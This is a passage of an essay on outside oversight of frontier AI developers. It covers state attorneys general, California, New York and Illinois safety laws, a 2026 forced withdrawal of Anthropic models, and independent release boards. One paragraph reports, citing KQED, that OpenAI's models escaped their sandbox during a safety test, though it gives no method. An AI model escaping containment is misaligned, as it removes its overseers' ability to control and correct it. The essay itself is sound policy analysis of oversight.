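Officials who had no part in the 2025 agreements have also become involved. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI on 24 August, after joining other states in a letter demanding transparency. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports of a Federal Trade Commission investigation into several developers.

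California also has a stake in OpenAI's success. The memorandum's opening pages mention thousands of jobs, tax revenue and more than a billion dollars a year in economic impact. Bonta listed OpenAI's promise to stay in the state among the things he had secured (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025)). This stake could make an attorney general reluctant to delay a profitable model, though Bonta still sued a year later.

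Jesse Fried told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure lowered the price investors would pay in a listing, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. A future attorney general could agree, so the officials who can enforce OpenAI's commitments can also release it from them.

### What state laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, rather than to the public.

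California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running when its models escaped. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, still considers it strong but says the work is not finished.

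New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. A developer with annual sales of $50 billion takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. The week's delay in the earlier illustration would cost 100 times the maximum penalty for a first violation.

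A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. These audits could show whether a company had followed its own release procedure. But if developers choose and pay the auditors, the reports may be as lenient as those in Gujarat were.

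None of the three laws appears to require an independent safety board, separate funding for overseers or a named person's consent to a release. But SB 53 requires a framework to cover internal governance, which gives companies a way to make their own rules enforceable. If OpenAI's framework required the committee's approval for every major model release, a release without that approval could lead to a state penalty.

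But a company that can be punished for breaking its promises has a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI has already done so, because the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it can be penalised for breaking, is a weaker version of the *Preparedness Framework*. The older document commits OpenAI to working with third parties on tests, while the newer one states only that it "may" seek outside input. The newer one also applies mainly to models that outsiders can use, and does not make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient.

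### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An executive order in June had called for "voluntary" government access to new models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the outcome amounts to licensing in practice.

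In this case Anthropic lost control of the release decision. It had already decided to release both models, and neither its directors nor the trustees could have kept them on sale by a vote. No overseer inside a developer is publicly known to have withdrawn a leading model from customers in this way.

The government's power was much less open to inspection than a good safety board's should be. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing models. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot easily judge whether officials are responding to a danger or to some other quarrel with the company. Anthropic had such a quarrel with the Pentagon that summer, though that does not show that the quarrel caused the withdrawal.

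### Whether boards or the law should come first

Supporters of outside enforcement can cite OpenAI's restructuring. Without pressure from two attorneys general, the nonprofit might have lost control of the business, and the safety committee might have lost its power to halt a release. Directors may also find it easier to use that power if they know the state can enforce it.

The opposing view is that law comes too late, which was one of the Anthropic founders' reasons for creating the trust. The delays since then support this view. Musk's case took 21 months to reach a verdict, which did not settle the main question. California sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and by then Astra had been out for about two months.

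The June withdrawal shows that a government can act quickly when it already has the power and does not have to prove its case first. Courts can also issue emergency orders, but someone with standing must know about the danger in time to ask for one. For most releases, people inside the company will have the test results first, so a board has to make the initial decision. Outside enforcement would matter most if executives ignored that decision or kept the results from the board.

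Since 2002, American law has required listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, which hires the outside auditor and decides how much the company must pay for the work. Legislators could similarly require AI developers to record an independent committee's consent to each release and to fund the committee's advisers. Officials would only have to check whether the company had obtained consent, not judge each model themselves. But the law would have to cover small trials, such as Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India.
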